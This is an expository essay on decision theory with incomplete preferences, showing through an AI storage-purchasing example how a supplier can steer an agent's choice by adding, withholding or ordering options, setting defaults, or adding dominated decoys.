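# Agenda and Menu Manipulation of Agents with Incomplete Preferences

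## Incomplete preferences and the power to supply options

An agent has complete preferences if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. If neither holds for some pair, its preferences are incomplete. Standard decision theory assumes completeness and uses it to show that a rational agent behaves as if maximizing a single utility function, which gives each option a numerical score. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory. Aumann thought that completeness, like the other axioms, was inaccurate as a description of real people, but he also doubted that rationality requires a definite comparison between every pair of options.

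Incomplete preferences matter most when someone else provides the options. An agent that can rank every option will choose from any list by its ranking, but if it cannot rank the leading candidates, its choice depends on something else, such as a rule of thumb, what it already has, or what it happened to see first. Whoever provides the options (the supplier, from here on) can often arrange these other influences, and so can steer the agent without lying to it or changing its preferences.

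### Incomparable options are not ties

Incomparability is easy to mistake for indifference, since in both cases the agent has no preference. The small-improvement test distinguishes them. In Joseph Raz's example, a person chooses between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two were equally good, any small improvement to one would make it the better option, but slightly higher pay doesn't seem to make the legal career better than the musical one.

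The agent prefers neither P nor Q to the other. It prefers P+, an improved version of P, to P itself, but does not prefer P+ to Q. If it were indifferent between P and Q, it would have to prefer P+ to Q as well, so it is not indifferent. Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable Values*, trace the preference version of this argument to a hint by Leonard Savage in 1954 and a 1958 paper by Duncan Luce, who credited Howard Raiffa.

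Not everyone accepts the conclusion. Some philosophers hold that one career is better, or that the two are equal, but the chooser doesn't know which. John Broome and others attribute the difficulty to vagueness, because "better" has borderline cases, as "bald" does. Ruth Chang argues that the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. These disputes about value leave the practical problem roughly unchanged, because on any of these views the chooser still has no ranking to act on. The first view, however, implies that more information could provide one.

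Researchers disagree about whether an observer can tell indifference from indecisiveness by choices alone. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, argued that incomparability disappears if one reads preferences straight off choices, because someone who picks x over y either will or will not take a small bribe to reverse the choice, and either answer looks like part of a ranking. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, disagreed. They relaxed a standard consistency condition on choices and showed that an observer may then be able to tell an indifferent agent from an indecisive one. Gerasimou (2021), in *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab*, designed an experiment to detect the difference, in which 282 subjects could take several gift-card bundles from each menu they saw. Subjects were forced to choose in one treatment but not in another.

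Confusing indifference with incomparability causes problems when AI systems learn from human judgments. Developers commonly show a person two answers from a language model and ask which is better. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that this forces a choice even when the person finds the answers incomparable. The person may then choose one way today and the other way tomorrow, and so appear irrational. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, instead allow four responses: better, worse, indifferent and incomparable. They treat "incomparable" as evidence of a conflict between objectives, such as speed and safety in a self-driving car, whereas the common workaround is to discard the comparison.

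### Preferences from a set of models

Conflicts of this sort suggest a simple way to construct incomplete preferences. Give the agent several ways of scoring its options, all of which it takes seriously, and let it count one option as better only when all the scores agree. Each utility function, forecast or probability assignment by which it scores options is a plausible model. One option dominates another if every plausible model scores it strictly higher:

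x dominates y if and only if m(x) > m(y) for every plausible model m.

Two different options are incomparable if neither dominates the other. A menu is the set of options the agent sees together, and an option is undominated if nothing else on the menu dominates it.

Dominance is transitive. Suppose x dominates y and y dominates z. Then m(x) > m(y) > m(z) on every model m, so x dominates z. No option scores strictly higher than itself, so a chain of dominance cannot return to its starting option, and any finite menu therefore has at least one undominated option.

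*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) distinguishes indecisiveness in beliefs, which is represented by several probability assignments, from indecisiveness in tastes, which is represented by several utility functions. Benavoli and colleagues give an example with two utility functions. An option that scores 9.47 and 3.05 beats one that scores 7.25 and 1.79, because it is higher on both. Compared with a third option, which scores 9.1 and 8.88, it is higher on the first function but lower on the second, so neither is ruled out.

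Modelling incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions requires surprisingly few assumptions. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001) showed in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* that, for preferences over lotteries, the standard axioms minus completeness lead to a set of utility functions instead of a single one. For preferences in general, Evren and Ok (2011) found in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations* that the conditions for such a representation are weak, except where the set of functions has to be finite.

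John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* describes the same idea using a committee whose members must all agree to any change. One member wants pepperoni on the pizza and the other wants mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever of the two it has. With finitely many options, any preferences without cycles can be represented by such a committee. Each member approves any trade that does not lower their own score, which is a slightly weaker test than dominance.

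### The purchasing agent

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to buy data storage. The agent cannot tell whether the company's data will grow slowly or fast, and it has one plausible model for each case. It scores every contract on both models, so (10,1) means a score of 10 if growth is slow and 1 if it is fast. The agent's default is what it has, or what happens if it accepts nothing. Here the default is to buy no storage, which scores (0,0).

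| Option | Slow growth | Fast growth | Dominates | Incomparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S: buy nothing (the default) | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| X: a cheap, small plan | 10 | 1 | S | Y, D, E, A |
| Y: a medium plan | 4 | 6 | S, D, A | X, E |
| D: the medium plan at a higher price | 3 | 5 | S, A | X, E |
| E: a very large plan | 1 | 13 | S, A | X, Y, D |
| A: a small trial package | 0.5 | 2 | S | X |

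Every contract dominates buying nothing. If all five are on the menu, X, Y and E are undominated. S does not count as a menu item unless otherwise stated.

A supplier might add any of the last three contracts on purpose. D is a dominated decoy, an added option that one existing option (Y) dominates but its rival (X) does not. E is an extreme option, which is undominated and scores very high on one model and very low on the other. A is only slightly better than the default, but X does not dominate it.

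X, D and Y also repeat the pattern of the lawyer and the clarinettist. X is incomparable to D, and also to Y, which improves on D by one point on each model. Incomparability is therefore different from a tie. If X tied with both D and Y, those two would have to tie with each other, but Y is better than D.

One could try to remove the problem with a completion, a full ranking that keeps every dominance judgment and fills in the missing comparisons. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) cites Szpilrajn's theorem that any partial order can be embedded in a total one, so a completion always exists, but there are many. If the slow-growth model gets weight w and the other model gets 1 − w, X scores 1 + 9w and Y scores 6 − 2w. X ranks higher if w is above 5/11 (about 0.45) and Y ranks higher if w is below it, but the agent's preferences don't determine w.

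Lotteries raise a more awkward issue. Lederman imagines a consumer who has no preference between keeping their current holdings and trading two oranges for four apples, or between keeping them and trading two apples for four oranges. A coin flip between the two trades gains one apple and one orange on average. An agent that values lotteries at their expected score on each model must therefore prefer the flip to what it has, although it doesn't prefer either possible result to what it has.

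The storage contracts produce the same clash. A coin flip between X and E averages (5.5, 7), which dominates Y, although neither X nor E dominates Y on its own. Lederman takes such cases as a reason to explore theories that reject the standard Independence axiom, which the set-of-utilities approach implies. The objection is serious, but it concerns lotteries, and the purchasing agent chooses only among definite contracts.

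### Bewley's theory and the pull of the default

In work first circulated in 1986, Bewley argued that an agent should keep what it has when offered something incomparable with it. His Knightian decision theory is named after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Bewley dropped completeness from a standard set of axioms and proved that, under the remaining ones, there is a set of probability distributions such that a person prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected value is higher on every distribution in the set. He then added the inertia assumption, which says that a person keeps the status quo unless they prefer an alternative to it.

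Suppose someone thinks the chance of a flood lies between 20% and 40%. Under Bewley's theory, they will buy a ticket that pays $1 if there is a flood only if it costs less than 20 cents, and they will sell one only for more than 40 cents. At prices in between, they neither buy nor sell.

Echenique, Miyashita and colleagues (2022), in *Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning*, compare Bewley's test with a stricter one, which requires the worst case of the new option to beat the best case of the old one. The stricter test would not rank Y above D, since Y's worst score is 4 and D's best is 5. Bewley's test does rank Y above D, because it compares the two contracts one model at a time.

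Bewley wrote that "inertia is not a consequence of rationality". It is an extra assumption consistent with rationality, and a person who moved to an incomparable option would not thereby be making a mistake. One argument for inertia is that it protects the agent against a money pump, a cycle of trades in which the agent loses a little money on each round. Haphazard choices among incomparable options could lead the agent into such a cycle. Inertia prevents this if the agent accepts a surprise offer only if it dominates what the agent holds, and each accepted offer becomes the new starting point.

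The theory comes in three versions, which differ in what they count as a new alternative. In the first, the alternative is a complete surprise, and the person compares it with their existing plan. In the second, the person may foresee the alternative, so an independence assumption is needed to guarantee that some undominated plan also shows inertia. In the third and loosest, people cannot plan for everything, and they change their approximate plans only for an improvement. Bewley admits that this can leave them worse off. In one example, a borrower ignores a small chance that insurance will become available. However small that chance was, borrowing slightly more and planning to insure if possible would have been better under every distribution.

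Nobody can predict a Bewley agent's decisions from its preferences alone, which bears directly on the supplier's power. Two people with the same set of distributions may settle on different undominated options, and neither will want to switch. Starting from S, the purchasing agent would accept any of the five contracts, but once it holds Y, it would refuse all the others. This agent follows strict acceptance, meaning that it switches only to an offer that dominates what it holds. Under permissive acceptance, it would be willing to switch to any offer that its current holding does not dominate.

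An agent that sees a whole menu at once needs a selection rule to choose among undominated options. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* uses agreement among all the models as an objective standard, and a worst-case rule for the choices that standard leaves open. Between X and Y, the worst-case rule picks Y, because Y's lowest score is 4 and X's is 1. A rule that averages the two models picks X, because X averages 5.5 and Y averages 5. Both rules are consistent with every dominance judgment the agent has made.

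### What the supplier controls

If an agent has complete preferences and no ties, a supplier can change the agent's choice by withholding the agent's favourite option or adding one the agent likes more. Adding an inferior option changes nothing. The order of offers doesn't matter, provided the agent sees them all and always keeps the best so far. The option the agent starts with matters only if it is better than everything on offer. A supplier has more ways to influence the choice of an agent with incomplete preferences.

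The supplier's most obvious power is to add options. If the supplier places D beside X and Y, both original contracts remain undominated, but the agent's selection rule may depend on whether D is present. If the supplier adds E, the agent has a third undominated contract to consider.

The supplier can also remove options or never show them. Y dominates D, so D is a poor choice while Y is on the menu. If the supplier withholds Y, D becomes an undominated alternative to X.

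A supplier who shows the agent every option can still influence the outcome by controlling the agenda, the order in which the agent receives or compares them. Suppose the agent starts with S and accepts an option only if it strictly prefers it to what it already has. If X comes first, the agent takes X and then turns down Y, but if the order is reversed, it ends up with Y.

Finally, the supplier may be able to fix the starting point. If the agent begins with Y already in place, perhaps because the order form came with that plan filled in, it will not switch to any of the other contracts. Favouring the starting point need not be an error, and *Rational choice with status quo bias* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2005) develops a theory of rational choice that allows for it. Bewley doubted that experimenters could easily manipulate a person's initial position, because people who expect further offers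 are hard to truly surprise. It should be easier to manipulate the initial position of a software agent that takes its default from a form.

None of these powers requires a false statement. When the supplier uses only its control of the options, the agent keeps the same two models and scores each contract correctly on both. Deception changes the scores. If the supplier exaggerated D's capacity and the agent scored it (5,7), D would appear to dominate Y. A supplier can also change the agent's models, and can do so honestly. If it had good evidence that slow growth is impossible, it could persuade the agent to drop that model, and Y would then beat X by 6 to 1.

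Withholding comes closest to deception. A supplier that leaves Y off the menu has said nothing false, but it would be lying if it added that no other plans were available. Setting a default can be hard to distinguish from persuasion, because the choice of default may itself carry information, as Gilboa and Wang (2017) observe in *On Deciding When to Decide*. An employee who knows little about pensions might do well to accept the default contribution, on the assumption that a benevolent administrator set it to the most common choice. An agent that reasons this way changes its models in response to how the supplier arranges the options, which is risky if the supplier is not benevolent. The purchasing agent makes no such inferences. Its scores don't depend on the menu, the agenda or the default, so any change in what it ends up with comes only from the supplier's control of the options.

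## What adding and removing options does to the undominated set

A supplier who adds or removes a contract can change which options are undominated and which of those the agent's selection rule picks. The undominated set depends only on dominance, so we can work out exactly how a supplier can change it without knowing the selection rule.

### Five conditions on choice

Economists use a few standard conditions to describe how choices from one menu should relate to choices from another. Below, M and N are menus, and C(M) is the set of options that a rule keeps from M. This set may contain more than one option. The economist Amartya Sen named the conditions alpha, beta and gamma. Aizerman's condition is named after the control theorist Mark Aizerman, and the economist Charles Plott introduced path independence in 1973.

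| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | If a rule keeps an option from a large menu, it also keeps it from any smaller menu that contains it. | If x ∈ C(N) and x ∈ M ⊆ N, then x ∈ C(M). |
| Beta | If a rule keeps two options from a small menu, then from a larger menu it keeps both or neither. | If x, y ∈ C(M), M ⊆ N and x ∈ C(N), then y ∈ C(N). |
| Gamma | If a rule keeps an option from each of two menus, it keeps it from the combined menu. | If x ∈ C(M) and x ∈ C(N), then x ∈ C(M ∪ N). |
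| Aizerman's condition | Deleting only rejected options lets no other rejected option in. | If C(N) ⊆ M ⊆ N, then C(M) ⊆ C(N). |
| Path independence | Choosing from each menu and then among the survivors gives the same result as choosing from everything at once. | C(M ∪ N) = C(C(M) ∪ C(N)). |

Alpha holds for anything that works like a simple ranking. For example, the world's highest mountain is in Asia, so it is also the highest mountain in Asia. Beta holds for ties. If two runners share a national record, either both hold the world record or neither does.

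*Partially Dominant Choice* (Gerasimou 2015) restates Sen's result that a rule which always keeps at least one option satisfies both alpha and beta exactly when it keeps the top options of a complete ranking, with ties allowed. An agent that keeps its undominated options can violate beta. The purchasing agent keeps both contracts from the menu {X, D} because they are incomparable. If the supplier adds Y, the agent still keeps X but drops D, because Y dominates D but not X, which is the same pattern as in the small-improvement test.

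### The undominated set satisfies the other four

Let U(M) be the set of undominated options in M. All menus here are finite.

The undominated set satisfies Alpha. Suppose x is in U(N), and M is a subset of N that contains x. Nothing in N dominates x, so nothing in M does either, and x is in U(M).

*Gamma.* If nothing in M dominates x and nothing in N dominates x, then nothing in M ∪ N dominates x.

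Neither proof uses the transitivity of dominance. Aizerman's condition does need it, because it relies on the lemma that if any option on a menu dominates x, then some undominated option on that menu dominates x. To prove the lemma, take an option y that dominates x. If y is undominated, the lemma holds. Otherwise, some option z on the menu dominates y, and by transitivity z also dominates x, so the same step can be repeated with z in place of y. Dominance has no cycles, so no option comes up twice, and on a finite menu the process must end at an undominated option that dominates x.

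*Aizerman's condition.* Suppose U(N) ⊆ M ⊆ N, so that M is N with only dominated options deleted. If x is in M but not in U(N), then by the lemma some member of U(N) dominates x. That member is still in M, so x is not in U(M). The deletion therefore adds nothing to the undominated set. By alpha, it removes nothing either, so U(M) = U(N). *A short way to stability* (2025) takes this equality as a single condition and calls any rule that satisfies both it and alpha a Plott function.

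The undominated set is path independent, meaning that U(U(M) ∪ U(N)) = U(M ∪ N). Anything in U(M ∪ N) comes from M or from N, and by alpha it is undominated there, so U(M ∪ N) ⊆ U(M) ∪ U(N) ⊆ M ∪ N. Going from M ∪ N to U(M) ∪ U(N) deletes only dominated options, so the undominated set doesn't change. The argument works for any rule with the same two properties. Aizerman and Andrei Malishevski proved that path independence is equivalent to alpha and Aizerman's condition together, a result that *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) relies on.

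Path independence matters when options arrive in batches. Suppose the supplier sends {X, D} and then {Y, A}. The agent keeps X and D from the first batch and Y from the second, compares the three, and drops D. It would end with {X, Y} however the supplier had divided the four contracts, provided it keeps every undominated option from each batch. If it picks a single contract from each batch instead, the division can affect which contract it ends up with.

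According to *Revealed Preferences for Matching with Contracts* (2019), Aizerman and Malishevski also showed that a path-independent rule keeps whatever is maximal on at least one of several relations. For the undominated set, those relations can be the completions. Ertemel (2026) proves in *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation* that an option is undominated on a menu exactly when some completion ranks it above everything else there. If y dominates x, every completion ranks y above x. If nothing on the menu dominates x, one can add to the dominance judgments that x is better than each of the other options on the menu. This creates no cycle, because no chain of dominance leads from any of those options back to x, so the enlarged set of judgments extends to a full ranking.

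These completions need not come from weighting the models. On the menu {X, Y, E}, Y ranks above X only if the weight on slow growth is below 5/11, and above E only if that weight is above 0.7, so no weight puts Y first. But the ranking Y, X, E, D, A puts Y first and is consistent with every dominance judgment.

An agent could still violate gamma even if it used both models' rankings, for example by keeping only the options that at least one model scores highest. It would keep Y from {X, Y} and from {Y, E} but drop it from {X, Y, E}, where X scores highest under slow growth and E scores highest under fast growth. A supplier could then get rid of Y by adding an option that doesn't dominate it.

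### What a supplier gains by adding or removing an option

Adding an option that something on the menu already dominates leaves the undominated set unchanged. If the supplier adds D, an inferior version of Y, to {X, Y}, the undominated options are still X and Y, because Y dominates D and everything that D dominates. The same is true however many inferior versions of Y the supplier adds.

If nothing on the menu dominates the new option, it joins the undominated set and displaces exactly the options it dominates. Adding Y to {X, D} changes the undominated set from {X, D} to {X, Y}, because Y dominates D but not X. E dominates neither X nor Y, so adding it to {X, Y} displaces nothing.

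Adding options to a menu cannot make a dominated option undominated. If Y dominates D and stays on the menu, a supplier who wants to sell D cannot make it undominated by adding other contracts.

The supplier can make a dominated option undominated only by removing every option that dominates it. Removing a dominated option leaves the undominated set unchanged, but removing an undominated one adds every option that only it dominated. If the supplier removes Y from {X, Y, D, A}, D becomes undominated, but A does not, because D still dominates it. To make the small trial package A undominated, starting from the full menu of five contracts, the supplier has to withhold Y, D and E, leaving only X and A.

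If the supplier also removes everything incomparable with the option, that option is the only undominated one left. The supplier can guarantee a sale of Y from the menu of five by withholding just X and E. Y dominates D and A, the other two options left, so any agent that always picks an undominated option will pick Y.

Removing options can also move the agent to an option that is worse on every model, which adding options cannot do. Suppose the agent would have picked p from the original menu but picks q after some additions. Since q is undominated on a menu that still contains p, p does not dominate q. Additions might still move the agent from Y to X, which is worse if growth is fast. But if Y is withheld from {X, Y, D}, an agent that would have picked Y may pick D, which is one point worse than Y on each model.

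A supplier can displace a contract by adding another only if every model scores the new one higher, but it can withhold a contract without offering anything better.

### When "better" is not transitive

All of this assumes that the agent compares every pair of options on the same models. Suppose instead that it uses a different test, under which z beats y and y beats x, but neither z nor x beats the other. On the menu {x, y, z}, only z is unbeaten. If the supplier removes y, which the agent was never going to pick, x becomes unbeaten too. Conversely, the supplier can eliminate x by adding y to {x, z}, even though y loses to z.

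Alpha and gamma still hold, because their proofs did not use transitivity. As Gerasimou notes, those two conditions characterize the choice of unbeaten options whenever the preferences have no cycles. But Aizerman's condition fails, and path independence fails with it.

This could happen if the agent consulted different models for different pairs. Suppose the fast-growth forecast times out whenever the purchasing agent compares X with Y, so the agent compares them on slow growth alone, where X beats Y by 10 to 4. The agent uses both models for every other pair, so Y beats D, while X and D remain incomparable. A supplier who wants the agent to choose X from the menu {X, D} can now add Y. Y beats D and X beats Y, so X is the only unbeaten contract. If both models had been available for every comparison, X and Y would both have been unbeaten. An agent that sends each comparison to a different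 specialist, or looks up only the forecast that seems relevant to the pair, could have the same problem.

Letting the models vote would not solve the problem, because every option can lose to another. If three models rank the options x > y > z, y > z > x, and z > x > y, then x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each by two votes to one.

### Waiting for a clear winner

A more cautious agent might pick an option only if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise defer, taking nothing. Gerasimou (2016), in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, studies this rule, called maximally dominant choice. He illustrates it with a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones, couldn't decide between them and left with neither. Schelling would happily have bought either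 one if it had been the only one in the shop.

Gerasimou proves that four conditions characterize the rule. First, the agent takes any option offered alone. Second, if it picks x and rejects y from one menu, it never picks y from any menu that contains x. Third, it satisfies alpha, which means that if it picks an option from a menu, it also picks that option from any smaller menu that contains it. Fourth, if it picks x from a menu that contains y, and picks y from another menu, it picks x from the two menus combined.

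If X is the only contract on offer, a purchasing agent that follows this rule buys it. If the supplier adds A, a poor contract that X doesn't dominate, the agent buys nothing and gets (0,0), although both contracts dominate that outcome. If the supplier then withdraws A, the agent buys X again. If the supplier instead adds a contract worth (11,3), which dominates both X and A, the agent buys the new contract. Adding A to a menu that contains only Y has no effect, because Y dominates A.

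Adding options to a menu cannot leave an agent that always picks an undominated option worse off on every model. It can leave this more cautious agent worse off on every model, and anyone who benefits from delay, such as its current storage provider, could exploit that with little effort. Bewley's inertia does not have this flaw, since an agent that follows it would accept either X or A in place of S.

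Gerasimou defends the rule on the grounds that the agent's purchases never contradict one another, which protects it from money pumps that can catch an agent that settles for a merely undominated option. But he acknowledges that the agent violates alpha if "take nothing" counts as an option, because it would then choose nothing from {X, A, nothing} and X from {X, nothing}. He calls whether such an agent is rational overall "to some extent a philosophical problem". Consistent purchases are little help to the company that needs storage if a supplier can prevent it from buying.

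An observer can use menu changes to learn why an agent defers. Gerasimou compares indecision with two other causes. If an agent defers because nothing on the menu is good enough, removing options won't make it act, but adding a good enough option will. If it defers because the menu is too complex, removing options may get it to act, but adding even an excellent one won't. An indecisive agent may act if options are removed, or if an option is added that dominates all the others.

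### Always picking exactly one option

An agent can reveal incomplete preferences by deferring. If it instead picks exactly one option from every menu, always makes the same pick from the same menu, and satisfies alpha, its choices look as if they came from a complete ranking.

To prove this, we rank x above y if the agent picks x from {x, y}. Every pair then has a ranking, since the agent always picks exactly one option. To check transitivity, suppose x ranks above y and y ranks above z. If the agent picked y from {x, y, z}, alpha would require it to pick y from {x, y}, but it picks x there. If it picked z, alpha would require it to pick z from {y, z}, but it picks y there. So it picks x from {x, y, z}. By alpha it also picks x from {x, z}, so x ranks above z.

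The last step is to show that the agent always picks the top-ranked option. If it picks x from a menu M, alpha requires it to pick x from {x, y} for every other y in M, so x ranks above every other option in M.

Gerasimou proves a slightly more general version, in which the agent may keep several options as long as it rejects at least one from every menu of two or more. Ertemel proves the single-choice result from path independence instead of alpha, and credits it to Plott.

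If the agent also never picks a dominated option, the ranking is a completion, because whenever x dominates y the agent picks x from {x, y}. Suppose the purchasing agent always gives slow growth a weight of 0.4. It then ranks the contracts E, Y, X, D, A. It may still regard X and Y as incomparable, but nobody could tell from its choices. The supplier would have no more influence over this agent's choices than over those of an agent with complete preferences.

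So if an agent always picks exactly one option and its choices still reveal incomplete preferences, something other than a fixed ranking must affect the pick. The pick might depend on the other options on the menu, as it does for agents that respond to decoys or extreme options. It might depend on history, such as what the agent already holds or which offer came first. Or the agent might choose at random. A supplier may be able to exploit any of these, but by the theorem, the agent can avoid all of them only by behaving as though its preferences were complete.

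### Sen's objection

Sen (1993) argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that a violation of alpha need not be a sign of irrationality or manipulation. He called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused", because nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

In one of Sen's examples, a guest at a party is offered a tray with several pears and one apple, and takes a pear because it is rude to take the last fruit of its kind. With a second apple on the tray, the guest would have taken an apple. In another example, someone accepts an invitation to coffee from a person they met a few hours ago. The acquaintance then adds the option of smoking marijuana together instead, and the invitee decides to go home. Going home was always an option, but the invitee has learned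 something about the acquaintance from the new offer.

Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, point out that the two examples work differently. The rule about the last apple cannot be stated without mentioning what else is on the tray. The person invited for coffee cares about what the host is like, and the menu matters only as evidence of that. They find the same use of evidence in an older example by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A diner offered steak or fish orders fish, then switches to steak on learning that the restaurant also serves frog's legs and snails, because only good restaurants serve those and a good restaurant can be trusted to cook a steak well.

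Removing options can also give a reasonable person grounds to change their choice. Bhattacharyya and colleagues describe a reader who chooses the government's newspaper when many are available. The government then bans every paper except its own and one friendly to it, and the reader stops reading newspapers in protest.

One reply to Sen is to describe the options more fully. If "taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" are different options, the guest hasn't reversed any preference. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show formally that choices that violate even a weak consistency condition under the original description can satisfy much stronger ones under a fuller description. But if each option's description includes the whole menu, no option appears on two menus, so the conditions can never fail and are useless as tests. To avoid this, the observer has to know which differences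 between menus matter to the agent, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues take this as support for Sen's point.

Knowing about a norm may not be enough to predict what someone will choose, because people weigh norms against other things. Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura proposed treating options that a norm forbids as if they were not on the menu. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years might take the last one despite a norm against it.

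The objection limits what an observer can infer from an agent's behaviour, but it doesn't affect the proofs about the undominated set, which follow from the definition of dominance. According to Bhattacharyya and colleagues, a violation shows only that two hypotheses can't both be true: that the observer has described the options in the way that matters to the agent, and that the agent's choices satisfy the condition under that description. For the purchasing agent, the description is correct by construction, since its scores never depend on the menu. If it picks X from {X, Y} and Y from {X, Y, D}, the selection rule must be responsible for the switch.

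With a real agent, an auditor would have to rule out the possibility that D carried information. One way is to give the agent the information without adding D. If the diner hears that the kitchen makes frog's legs but has run out, and orders steak from the two-dish menu, the earlier switch was a response to evidence. This check wouldn't work for the guest at the party, who would still be taking the last apple after hearing that there had been two. It also doesn't show that the evidence was reliable, since a bad restaurant that knows how diners reason could add snails to its menu just to sell more steak.

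## Adding a dominated decoy

An agent that can buy the medium plan Y has no reason to buy D, the same plan at a higher price. Adding D to {X, Y} leaves the undominated set unchanged, and an agent with a fixed ranking of the contracts would ignore it. But an agent that cannot rank X against Y must still choose somehow, and D creates a difference between them, because only Y is better than another option on the menu. That difference is unrelated to how fast the company's data will grow, which is what the agent would need to know.

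Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported in 1982 that such a decoy draws people towards the option that dominates it. Marketing researchers call this the attraction effect. Economists have since proposed several selection rules that would produce it. A supplier needs to know which rule the agent follows, because when a decoy works and what cancels it depend on the rule.

Decoys are easy to make. If Y scores higher than X on at least one model, the supplier can copy Y and lower all the copy's scores by a small enough amount. Y dominates this decoy, but X doesn't, because X still scores lower than the decoy on that model. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a different assumption, that people find dissimilar options hard to compare: if two options are dissimilar enough, some decoy will distort the choice in favour of a given one.

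A supplier who would rather sell X can use the same method. Let B be the small plan at a higher price, with scores of (9, 0.5). X dominates B, while Y and D are incomparable with it. An agent that always picks an undominated option will never buy B or D while X and Y are on the menu, so the supplier can advertise either decoy without having to deliver it.

### Choosing an option that beats something

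The simplest of these rules comes from Gerasimou, who calls it partially dominant choice. The agent keeps an option if nothing on the menu dominates it and it dominates at least one other option there. If no option on the menu dominates another, the agent keeps them all. In symbols:

C(M) = M if no option in M dominates another; otherwise

C(M) = {x ∈ M : nothing in M dominates x, and x dominates some y in M}.

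The agent may pick any option the rule keeps, so from {X, Y} it may pick either contract. From {X, Y, D} it must pick Y, since X dominates nothing in that menu. If the supplier replaces D with B, the agent must pick X. The agent's scores and its judgments about which contracts dominate which stay the same throughout.

Gerasimou proves that three conditions characterize the rule for an agent that always picks something:

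1. If the agent keeps only x from {x, y}, it never keeps y from a menu that contains x.
2. If it rejects anything from a menu, every option it keeps would be its only choice in a pair with some rejected option.
3. If it keeps x from each of several menus, and x is its only choice from at least one of them that has two or more options, it keeps x from the combined menu.

To prove this, say that x beats y if the agent keeps only x from {x, y}. By the first condition, nothing on a menu beats an option that the agent keeps. By the second, if the agent rejects anything, each option it keeps beats something on the menu. Conversely, suppose that nothing on the menu beats x, and that x beats some option y on it. The agent then keeps x from every pair on the menu that includes x, and keeps only x from {x, y}, so by the third condition it keeps x from the whole menu. If no option on the menu beats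 any other, the second condition implies that the agent rejects nothing. Options cannot beat one another in a cycle, because the agent would then have to reject everything on a menu made up of that cycle.

The decoy works because the third condition is a weaker form of gamma. The agent may choose X from {X, Y} and from {X, D}, so gamma would require that it may also choose X from {X, Y, D}. The weaker condition doesn't require this, because X isn't the only choice from either pair. It does require that the agent may still choose Y, which is the only choice from {Y, D}.

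The first condition means that if the agent would always pick X from {X, Y}, the supplier can't add a decoy that makes it pick Y while X is available. Gerasimou's decoys only break ties between incomparable options. Castillo (2017), in *The attraction effect and its explanations*, calls Gerasimou's model the only economic model built explicitly on the idea that a decoy changes how people decide, rather than how much weight they give each attribute.

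An observer who saw such an agent choose only from {X, Y, D} would find that it never takes X when Y is available, and might wrongly conclude that it prefers Y to X. Gerasimou shows that this inference, which is standard in welfare economics, is unreliable for his rule unless some demanding conditions hold. Offering the contracts in pairs avoids the problem, because the agent sometimes picks X from {X, Y} and never picks D from {Y, D}.

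### When the agent may also buy nothing

*Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Behavioral Model* (Gerasimou, 2015) gives a version of the rule for an agent that doesn't have to choose. This agent takes nothing if no option on the menu dominates another. Otherwise it follows the same rule as before.

The agent buys nothing from {X, Y}, so the company gets (0,0). If the supplier adds D, the agent buys Y and the company gets (4,6). The decoy has a larger effect here than in the forced version because it turns no sale into a sale. Gerasimou notes experiments consistent with this, in which decoys had more effect on people who were free not to choose. The company is also better off on both models, so manipulation by decoy need not hurt the buyer. The more cautious agent that waits for an option at least as good as everything else would still buy nothing from {X, Y, D}.

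Read literally, the definition implies that an agent offered X alone would buy nothing, since there is no other contract for X to dominate. But Gerasimou elsewhere describes an indecisive agent as one that would take any of the options if that option were the only one available, so it seems best to apply the rule only to menus of two or more contracts.

Gerasimou has a separate rule for cases where the default is the same kind of option as the others. For example, a person choosing among three insurance policies may already hold one of them, rather than being uninsured and able to walk away with nothing. An agent who already holds one of the policies follows strict acceptance, but switches only to an option that nothing on the menu dominates.

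Under this rule, D has no effect on an agent that already holds X. Y doesn't dominate X, so the agent keeps X whatever else is on the menu. But a decoy can be more useful as the default than as another menu item. If a supplier who controls the default fills in D on the order form, the agent moves to Y, because Y dominates D and X doesn't. Adding B to help X won't change this, since the agent now compares every option with D.

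### An option that both candidates dominate

So far the menu has not included S, the option of buying nothing. Suppose the agent's software lists S in the table with the contracts, so that the menu is {X, Y, D, S}. X and Y both dominate S. Since each now dominates something, Gerasimou's original rule keeps both, and D no longer affects the choice.

Any option that both X and Y dominate would do the same, however bad it was. A seller of X could cancel the decoy's effect by listing a useless contract that scores (0.1, 0.1). The result also violates alpha, since the agent may pick X from {X, Y, D, S} but not from {X, Y, D}.

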